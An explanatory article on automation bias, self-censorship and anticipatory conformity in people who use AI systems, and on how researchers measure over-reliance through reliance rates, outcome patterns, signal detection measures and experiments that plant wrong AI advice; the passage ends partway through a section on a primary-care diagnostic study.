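# Behavioural signs of automation bias and self-censorship in users of AI systems, and how they are measured

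## What are automation bias, self-censorship and anticipatory conformity?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other available evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Self-censorship is withholding or softening lawful expression for fear of consequences. Anticipatory conformity is changing one's behaviour in advance to match what one believes a monitoring or evaluation system rewards. These concepts developed separately, in aviation psychology, the study of free speech and research on the computerised office, and all of them are older than the chatbots and scoring tools to which researchers now apply them.

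A radiologist reads a scan correctly, then sees that an AI system has classified it differently and wrongly, and changes the reading to match. Someone types a question about an illness into a chatbot, pauses, and deletes it unsent. A job applicant who relies a good deal on intuition learns that software will score the answers, and plays the intuition down. Researchers have recreated versions of the radiologist's and applicant's cases in experiments. But someone who saw only these actions could conclude little about their causes, because the radiologist may have noticed something on a second look, the chatbot user may have remembered the answer, and the applicant may describe themselves slightly differently to every employer.

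### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from cockpit research in the 1990s. The aviation industry and its regulators had promoted automation in aircraft to reduce human error, and flight computers were taking over navigation, the choice of fuel-efficient routes and the detection of faults. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that these aids removed some errors and introduced others. *Automation Bias*, a simulator study of airline-style "glass" cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described the bias as using automated signals as a "heuristic replacement" for an alert search through the available information. The pilot treats the computer's message as a shortcut and stops consulting the other instruments.

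The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an incorrect automated output, as the radiologist does. An omission error is failing to act because the automated system gave no prompt. The radiologist would have made an omission error if the AI had marked nothing on the scan and they had then missed a tumour they would have caught without the AI.

People also miss events on ordinary instruments, so Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA from about 1998, tested whether automation contributes to omission errors. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group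 that the aid could be wrong or stay silent, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

That is a large effect, and the design makes it hard to explain away as general inattention, because the unaided group missed almost nothing. On these averages, about thirteen of every fourteen misses in the aided group would not have happened without the aid. (Skitka elsewhere gives the aided group's accuracy on the six events as 65%, but the reported mean works out at 59%.)

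The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The aided students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Skitka did not compare them with the unaided students here, because students without the aid could not follow its instructions. This seems a little strict, since an unaided student could still have pressed the same wrong button, and the rate of such errors, though presumably low, would have served as a comparison.

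Over the whole session, though, the aided students gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. Anyone who looked only at overall performance would have found no sign of a bias.

There is some reason to count commission and omission errors separately. In a follow-up with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, Skitka taught one group explicitly about both kinds. That group made 2.59 commission errors out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for students given the normal training, but the lesson had no detectable effect on omission errors. Three other measures did not reliably reduce either kind: telling students that they must verify every instruction, adding the word "Verify" to each message, and giving the pilot a second crew member. One plausible explanation is that a forewarned person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue to check anything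 when the system gives no message.

Aviation researchers also use the term complacency for watching an automated system less closely than one should, usually because it has worked well so far. A complacent operator detects fewer malfunctions than under manual control. Complacency overlaps heavily with the omission error, and some researchers would merge the concepts. Where the distinction is useful, complacency means paying too little attention while monitoring, and automation bias means giving the system's output too much weight in a decision. Someone who isn't complacent can examine all the evidence carefully and still accept the output when the evidence contradicts it.

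### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the observable use of an AI output in a decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a clerk may distrust a piece of software but have to use its recommendations because their employer requires it.

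Skitka's students underestimated the aid, putting the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed it even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered that questionnaire after the task, so some of them may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves. A measure of trust is at best a clue to how much people rely on an aid and cannot replace a record of what they did.

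Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and its rate is the share of wrong advice accepted. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. It has to be judged case by case because a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well without telling good advice from bad. Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of reliance, because the person may have reached the same answer independently. Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 papers excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switched decisions.

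Policy writers often use "automation bias" and "over-reliance" interchangeably. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines automation bias as the tendency of users "to overly rely on AI systems". This definition merges an outcome, over-reliance, with one of its possible causes, automation bias. A newcomer who cannot judge a piece of advice may accept it because the system is usually right. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the newcomer has over-relied, but it is odd to call this a bias because they had no better evidence to ignore.

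### Self-censorship

Researchers disagree about what self-censorship covers. In *Self-Censorship Orientation*, Sharvit, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2018) define it as intentionally and voluntarily withholding information from others when no formal obstacle prevents its release. They limit information to facts that the person believes to be true and deliberately exclude opinions. They contrast this with an earlier definition by Hayes, Glynn and Shanahan, which describes self-censorship as hiding one's true opinion from an audience that seems likely to disagree.

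Neither definition fits the deleted chatbot question very well. A question is not a fact that the user has, and it need not express an opinion. The chatbot is also not obviously an audience that disagrees, and the user may be more worried about who else could read the log. The broader account in *Self-censorship in academia*, which Kováts and Rónay wrote for the Council of Europe, fits better. It includes people who moderate their speech against their own preferences as well as those who say nothing, so a question that the user makes vaguer before sending also counts.

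The element of fear comes from law. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, describes the conventional legal view that a chilling effect occurs when fear of legal punishment or of harm to privacy deters a person from saying or doing something lawful. Self-censorship is what the individual does, while a chilling effect is the resulting drop in lawful expression or inquiry, traced to a law, a threat or the awareness of being watched. Including fear in the definition excludes some cases that interest psychologists. Sharvit and colleagues stress that people often keep quiet to protect a group they belong to, without thinking of any danger to themselves.

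If a chatbot refuses to answer or a filter blocks a message, the system has done the censoring, and the user has withheld nothing. Censorship and self-censorship are harder to tell apart once people learn what is likely to be blocked. Sharvit and colleagues cite research on Turkish translations of books about the First World War, in which translators and editors censored passages on the Armenian genocide, partly to avoid official censorship. A chatbot user who has met several refusals may likewise stop asking. This is self-censorship if the user fears a flagged account or a report to an employer, but probably not if they merely expect another refusal and can't be bothered to ask.

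Ordinary discretion looks the same as self-censorship from outside. The difference is whether the person would have spoken if the feared consequence had been removed. A doctor who leaves a patient's name out of a prompt would very likely do so even with a guarantee that nobody could ever read the exchange. With that guarantee, the user who deleted the question about an illness may well have sent it.

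### Anticipatory conformity

The term anticipatory conformity comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard Business School scholar, who discussed it in the 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Zuboff had spent five years studying computers in workplaces, from sensors in paper mills to data entry in back offices. According to a Los Angeles Times review (1988), Zuboff compared the closely monitored office to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards could see every inmate without being seen. Because inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching, they had reason to behave as if one always was.

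In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) later wrote that anticipatory conformity assumes a conscious choice to conform, made to escape sanctions or blend in. It also assumes that this conduct could at least possibly differ from "the behavior one would have performed" otherwise. The job applicant fits this description, except that the motive is to win something rather than to avoid a penalty. Research on AI judges needs to cover both motives, since a scoring system can reward as well as punish.

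Scholars disagree about whether the choice must be conscious. Penney argues that lawyers have focused too much on silence, and that chilling effects also shape what people do say and do, pushing them towards what they take to be the norm. This brings the chilling effect close to anticipatory conformity. But *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a later book by Penney, says that people may conform without knowing it. If that is right, interviews and questionnaires will miss part of the effect, because people can't report conformity they are unaware of.

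Conforming is different from being persuaded. Psychologists of conformity separate private acceptance, in which people come to believe what the majority believes, from public compliance, in which they go along outwardly but keep their own view. Sharvit and colleagues set out this distinction for human groups, and it also applies when software does the judging. An applicant who reads the job description and sincerely concludes that analysis matters more than intuition has changed their mind, while one who still prizes intuition but hides it from the scoring system has conformed. A natural test is to remove the judge and see whether the old behaviour returns, but this is imperfect because a habit acquired under observation may persist afterwards without any change of belief.

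### The missing baseline

All three definitions compare what a person did with a baseline, which is what the same person, or a comparable one, would have done without the AI system or without knowing about it. An observer can't see this baseline in a single act, which is why the radiologist, the chatbot user and the applicant are hard to judge from the outside.

Researchers usually obtain a baseline in one of two ways. They can observe the same person twice, for instance by having the radiologist commit to a reading before seeing the AI's suggestion. This gives a comparison for every case, but it changes the task, because people who have already written down an answer may defend it, or look harder than if they had seen the suggestion at the outset. Researchers can also compare groups, as Skitka did, which leaves the task unchanged but gives only an average. No single gauge missed by an aided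 student could be attributed to the aid, since unaided students occasionally missed one too.

Measuring over-reliance requires knowing the right answer as well as the baseline. Without the right answer, researchers can't tell whether a changed reading is a mistake or a correction. Skitka knew the right answer because the experiment was designed so that the gauges were always correct. In a hospital, the right answer may not be known until a biopsy months later, and in hiring it may never be known, because the employer does not see how the rejected applicants would have done.

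Self-censorship is difficult to study for a different reason, because the evidence is something the user didn't do. Only software that records typing can capture a deleted draft, and even that software can't capture a question the user never typed. This lack of evidence has also had consequences in court. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* recounts that in 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed claims about the chilling effects of government surveillance as too subjective and speculative.

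Researchers studying anticipatory conformity may lack an unaffected baseline. Zuboff argues that workers could drop the required behaviour when they left the Panopticon, but that pervasive data collection leaves people nowhere to go unobserved, so deliberate conformity gradually becomes automatic. Zuboff does not test this theoretical claim. If it is even partly right, a researcher who compares people with and without a particular AI judge will understate the effect, because the comparison group has already adapted to being watched.

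The table pairs each sign with the comparison it requires and with the innocent explanation that a researcher would most need to rule out.

| Phenomenon | Observable sign | Baseline needed | Commonest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, commission error | Acts on a wrong output despite better evidence | Decision on the same case without the output, plus the right answer | Would have made the same mistake alone |
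| Automation bias, omission error | Misses an event that the system did not announce | Detection of the same event without the system | The event was hard to notice anyway |
| Self-censorship | Deletes, blurs or never sends a lawful message | What the person would say with no consequence to fear | Discretion, or loss of interest |
| Anticipatory conformity | Shifts answers or conduct towards what the system supposedly rewards | Answers or conduct with no such judge, or with a human one | A sincere change of mind |

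## How is over-reliance calculated from people's decisions?

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up giving the same answer as the AI system. Researchers call this the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

Suppose an AI system classifies 100 cases and gets 80 right, and two reviewers, Anna and Ben, check its outputs. Both accept 90 outputs, so both have an agreement fraction of 90%. But Anna accepts all 80 right outputs and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, while Ben accepts 70 right outputs and all 20 wrong ones. If a reviewer who rejects a wrong output always replaces it with the right answer, Anna gets 90 cases right and Ben gets 70, which is 10 fewer than he would have got by accepting every output.

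Two other rates tell these reviewers apart:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Anna's over-reliance rate is 50% and her under-reliance rate is zero, while Ben's rates are 100% and 12.5%. Anna accepted 10 of the 20 wrong outputs she saw, which gives the 50%. An easy mistake is to divide by all 100 of her cases instead, which gives 10% and makes her look more careful than she was.

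Even so, neither rate shows that the AI misled anyone. Anna might have made the same ten mistakes working alone.

### One answer or two

In a one-step design, participants see the case and the AI's advice together and answer once. In a two-step design, they answer, see the advice, and answer again. The two-step design comes from psychological research on how people use advice from other people, and it is now much more common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step design and four used a one-step design, with some using both.

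Researchers can measure accuracy, agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance in a one-step study. If they add a control group, as Skitka did, they can also measure the AI's average effect, but they can't tell whether any particular participant changed their mind.

A two-step study records, for each case, whether the AI's advice changed the person's decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this record matters ethically as well as statistically, because advice that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis is quite different from advice that fails to correct a wrong one.

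The two-step design, in which people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and once after, may lead them to defend their first answer. It is also less realistic, because a lot of decision software shows its output at once. A study that makes everyone think first can't measure how the advice affects people who would otherwise have skipped the thinking, and they may be the ones who over-rely most. Some people also change their answer whenever they get a second look, so a switch isn't always due to the advice. Measuring how often this happens requires a control group that answers twice without any advice.

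### The eight possible outcomes

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so every case falls into one of eight patterns. Researchers often write these as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The pattern 100 means a right first answer, wrong advice and a wrong final answer, as in the case of the radiologist who gives up a correct reading.

Suppose a third reviewer, Clara, judges the same 100 cases in a two-step study where each case has two possible answers. Before seeing the advice, she gets 62 right. The table sorts her cases into the eight patterns and shows how the three main views in Raees and Papangelis's review label each one.

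| First answer, advice, final answer | Clara's cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
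| 100 | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, which ignores the person's first answer. On this view, any wrong final answer after wrong advice is over-reliance, and any wrong final answer after right advice is under-reliance. One-step studies can only use this view.

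The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues and also accounts for ten studies. It counts only the four patterns in which the person and the AI disagree at the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the other four partly because, when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when someone abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed.

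Only two studies use the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology pushes people towards better or worse decisions. It labels all eight patterns. Its term "beneficial over-reliance" means dropping a wrong answer for right advice, which nearly everyone else would call appropriate reliance.

The views differ most over the pattern 000, where Clara and the AI make the same mistake and she sticks with it. The traditional view counts these eight cases as over-reliance, while the appropriateness view discards them. Which is better depends on the question. All eight matter to a hospital that employs Clara to catch the AI's errors, whatever their cause. But they are not evidence for a researcher who wants to know whether the AI biased her judgement, because she had no correct judgement to override.

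The digits also fail to record some switches to the AI's answer when a task has more than two possible answers. Someone might first choose one wrong diagnosis and then switch to a different wrong diagnosis suggested by the AI. The AI plainly influenced this person, but the pattern is still 000, so a researcher who discards every 000 will miss the case.

### From patterns to rates

The next table gives the standard formulas and Clara's results. In the last two rows, each three-digit number stands for the number of cases with that pattern.

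| Measure | Formula | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 88/100 = 0.88 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 30/42 = 0.71 |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Under-reliance rate | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 6/80 = 0.075 |
| Relative AI reliance | 011 ÷ (011 + 010) | 24/30 = 0.80 |
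| Relative self-reliance | 101 ÷ (101 + 100) | 6/12 = 0.50 |

Schemmer and colleagues devised the last two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when their own is wrong and the AI's is right. Clara switched in 24 of 30 such cases. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps a right answer when the AI contradicts it. Clara kept six of 12. Her final accuracy was 80%, up from 62% before the advice, but she would have scored the same by accepting every output. She accepts correction well but resists wrong advice poorly. The switch fraction of 0.71 does not show this difference because it counts good and bad switches alike.

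Clara's over-reliance is 70% under the traditional view. Counting only the cases where she was initially right and the AI was wrong, it is 50%, which is one minus her relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis's appendix gives a third formula, which divides the right answers she gave up by all her initial disagreements with the AI, including those where the AI was right. The result is 6/42, or 14%. All three calculations are arithmetically correct, and all are called over-reliance. For automation bias, the 50% figure seems the most informative because it covers only the cases where Clara's own correct judgement was the better evidence.

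This estimate of over-reliance is also imprecise: it is based on only 12 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. The problem gets worse as AI systems improve. If the AI were right 95% of the time and Clara 60%, she would be right and the AI wrong in only about three of every 100 cases. This is one reason experimenters insert wrong advice on purpose.

Reporting only one of Schemmer and colleagues' two measures can be misleading, because a change to the system may improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested several ways of explaining an AI's advice. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9%, compared with explanations based on the features of the case. But they lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6%, compared with no explanation.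 These ranges are wide, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

Numerical answers need a different measure, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. Suppose someone estimates the cost of a repair at 100 euros, the AI's estimate is 160, and the person settles on 145. The weight of advice is

(final − first) ÷ (advice − first) = (145 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.75

The weight of advice is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. If someone first estimates a repair at 100 euros, is advised 160 and settles on 145, the weight is 0.75. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it entirely. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero, and it is erratic when the two are close. *Under what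 influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula with absolute values, so a person who moved away from the same advice by dropping to 55 would also score 0.75. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would make the original example 1.33. All these versions measure only how far people moved, so they don't show whether moving to 145 was a mistake, as it would be if the repair really costs 100 euros.

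### Willingness to override and the ability to discriminate

A reviewer can reduce their over-reliance rate by rejecting more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a reviewer's general willingness to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it as follows. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of right advice that a person follows, and F, the false alarm rate, the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

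d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The value of d′ measures how well a person discriminates between right and wrong advice, and is zero for someone who follows both equally often. The value of c measures a person's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and is negative for those who lean towards accepting it and positive for those who lean towards rejecting it.

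Berger and colleagues assume that people change their minds only when they disagree with the AI, so in their model H equals relative AI reliance and F equals one minus relative self-reliance. Clara's figures of 0.8 and 0.5 give a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −0.42, which means she has some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and leans towards accepting advice.

Anna and Ben gave no first answers, so their rates have to be calculated over all outputs. Anna accepted every right output, so her hit rate is 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes the usual correction, which is to add one half to the number of accepted outputs and one to the total. Anna's hit rate becomes 80.5/81 and her d′ about 2.5. Ben's d′ is about −0.85, which is worse than guessing, because he was more likely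 to accept wrong outputs than right ones.

The same paper defines a hit the other way round, as an error that the reviewer corrects. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so comparing c across studies requires knowing which definition each one uses. The paper also describes over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes", so the best value of c depends on how serious missed errors and false alarms are.

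*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides data for trying this out. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from a multi-modal AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Each participant saw 16 listings and answered once per listing. The AI was right on 75% of trials.

Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. Mishra and colleagues point out that an override was therefore more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. This ratio partly reflects the fact that there was three times as much right advice to override. Dividing by the number of opportunities gives override rates of 20.8/75, or about 28%, for right advice and 9.7/25, or about 39%, for wrong advice. Participants were therefore better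 than chance at spotting errors, but not by much, with a d′ of about 0.31. Their overall accuracy was about 64%, and they would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice.

The experiment also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to discrimination. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. Each display was tested with and without written explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest, but participants were only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. With the richest display, they followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). On these figures, d′ rises only from 0.31 to 0.38, while c falls from −0.31 to −0.56.

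The richer display mostly made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, which raises accuracy when the AI is right three times out of four. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved in the same way, accuracy would have been 55.8% with the plainest display and 56.4% with the richest.

This was partly because participants found agreement between the two separate verdicts persuasive. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, which made agreement uninformative. I hesitate to call the participants irrational, though, because agreement between two sources is often a good sign and they had no obvious way of knowing that it wasn't one here.

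In contrast, Berger and colleagues found that people tended to reject the AI's advice when it conflicted with their own answer. They analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. In cases of conflict, people adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people told correct advice from wrong advice slightly better than the car buyers did, but were much more reluctant to accept advice.

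The car buyers followed 61% of wrong advice, compared with 20% in Berger and colleagues' data, but much of that gap may come from how the rates are calculated. The 61% includes every case where a participant would have made the AI's mistake unaided, whereas the 20% covers only people who began with the right answer. Giving an answer first may also make people stick to it. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and checked how often a second person, who had not seen the advice, agreed with the AI. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as the participants who had received the advice. This fits the idea that people stick to their answers, but the participants who received the advice had all just got the case wrong, so they may have found it harder.

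Separating d′ from c also helps in choosing a remedy. Berger and colleagues calculate final accuracy from the person's accuracy alone, p, and the AI's accuracy, q:

final accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The three terms cover cases where the person and the AI are both right, cases where the person rightly resists the AI's advice, and cases where the person rightly switches to it. For Clara, the formula gives 0.496 + 0.062 + 0.243, or about 80%, which matches her actual score. In one of the datasets, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, against 87% for the AI, so they could have improved their accuracy a lot just by accepting more advice. In another, on the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%. Their willingness to accept advice was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination between good and bad advice would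 have made much difference.

### Influence, chance and the lack of a standard

People can also agree with an AI by chance. If a radiologist and an AI system each call 80% of scans normal, they will agree on 68% of scans even if their judgements are completely unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Statisticians correct for this with coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Campagner and colleagues use such a coefficient to define an influence index:

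influence index = chance-adjusted agreement with the AI after the advice − chance-adjusted agreement before it

The influence index was calculated for four two-step studies of medical professionals, and two of them show that it can differ even when final agreement with the AI is similar. In one, 12 radiologists looked for lesions in 120 knee MRI scans. In the other, seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in 12 spinal X-rays. Final agreement with the AI was 71% and 72%, but the influence index was 0.00 for the MRI study and 0.27 for the X-ray study. The radiologists mostly agreed with the AI before they saw its advice, while the orthopaedists moved towards its advice after seeing it.

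The contrast is probably real, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact values. The X-ray study contains only 84 pairs of answers. When Campagner and colleagues split the MRI study by type of user and type of advice, every subgroup had a positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18, which seems inconsistent with an overall value of zero. The index also counts moves towards right and wrong advice equally, so a high value is not in itself good or bad.

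Their measure of automation bias is more debatable. It compares the odds of the pattern 100, where a person gives up a right answer, with the odds of 101, where they keep it. Campagner and colleagues interpret a value close to or below 1 as no significant indication of automation bias. Clara has six cases of each, so she scores 1 and passes. Yet she gave up half of the right answers that the AI contradicted, which is the behaviour the measure is supposed to detect.

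Papers that use the same formula can still report different results for the same study. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, analyse largely the same medical studies as Campagner and colleagues, with the same measure of appropriate reliance. This measure is the share of all cases in which people respond well to the advice, including cases where they already agreed with it and their confidence then moved in the right direction. For a study in which 21 medical professionals read 20 heart traces, Cabitza and colleagues report a value of 0.17, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.52. Their overall figures are 0.28 and 0.51 respectively. Different ways of averaging across studies might explain the gap between the overall figures, but not the gap for a single study. The discrepancy matters in practice because Cabitza and colleagues suggest corrective measures for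 values below 0.20, and only their own figure for the heart-trace readers falls below that threshold.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not yet agreed on metrics. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 under-reliance, and many added a trust scale. Until there is a standard, the raw counts for each of the eight patterns are probably the most useful thing a study can publish, because readers can use them to recalculate nearly every rate above when each case has two possible answers.

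All of these rates are harder to apply to chatbots because they assume a question with a known answer and a moment at which the person accepts or rejects the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a conversation with a language model often has neither. A user may accept the model's argument but not its recommendation, or keep one paragraph of a draft and rewrite the rest, and an early suggestion may shape everything the user asks afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much the user's final text differs from their own earlier draft, or how closely its meaning follows the model's output. Either would measure reliance, but someone would still have to judge whether the borrowed parts were good before calling it over-reliance.

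## What happens when researchers plant wrong AI advice?

Because good AI systems seldom give wrong advice, many researchers plant errors, inserting wrong outputs on purpose to see whether the user catches them.

Planting errors also helps researchers separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. AI systems tend to make mistakes on hard cases, which people would often have got wrong by themselves. If researchers choose at random which cases come with wrong advice for each participant, some participants get right advice on a question and others get wrong advice on the same question, so its difficulty affects both groups equally. Researchers have to hide that they are planting errors, because people who expect errors will look for them. They also need a baseline from people who work without AI.

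Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, met all these conditions in three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in the pooled analysis. They used seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short rationale either way.

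In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Another 238 could open the chat, and they answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points with right advice and lowered it by about 14 with wrong advice (Shaw and Nave's abstract gives 15). These averages include questions on which the participant never opened the chat, so the effect on people who read the advice was presumably larger.

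People with access to the chatbot also reported more confidence, 77% on average compared with 65% for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

### Why the group without AI matters

Shaw and Nave needed the people who worked alone to divide the gap of nearly 40 points between right and wrong advice into benefit and harm. An earlier experiment with radiologists lacked this comparison. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed that it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the supposed system some credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

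| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist chose the right category only two or three times on average. But the 60-point fall doesn't measure the harm, because it is measured from their score with right suggestions, not their unaided score. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. Right suggestions may have helped, because all three groups scored about 80% with them, although one would expect the least experienced readers to do noticeably worse unaided.

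*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a smaller study that includes the missing comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. The cancers they missed are omission errors. The fall of 32 percentage points is a direct estimate of the harm, but a rough one, because the study had so few readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the set of cases with AI errors.

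### Accepting wrong advice and being misled by it

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI output with minimal scrutiny. When the chatbot was wrong and participants had opened the chat, they accepted its answer 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time in all three experiments combined. The combined figure includes a group who earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had got it right. That group accepted only 57.9% of wrong answers, which lowers the combined figure. In the remaining combined cases, participants rejected the chatbot's answer and either got the question right (19.7%) or still got it wrong (7.1%).

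Both figures cover only the questions on which participants opened the chat, and they often left it closed. In the first experiment, they opened it on 52.8% of the questions with wrong advice and accepted the wrong answer on 79.8% of those. They therefore accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of all questions with wrong advice (0.528 × 0.798).

Even 42% overstates how often the chatbot misled anyone. The planted error was the answer people are most inclined to give on their own, and the group without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points, which is a third of 42. So in about two-thirds of the cases where someone accepted the wrong answer, they would have got the question wrong anyway. This calculation assumes the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't open it.

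"Surrender" is a slightly strong word for what the experiment recorded, because Shaw and Nave classify people by their final answers. They count someone as having surrendered even if that person thought of the tempting answer, opened the chat to check it and found that the chatbot agreed. They also count someone who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) makes the same correction for errors that nobody planted. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, a diagnostic assistant listened and displayed its suggestions. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

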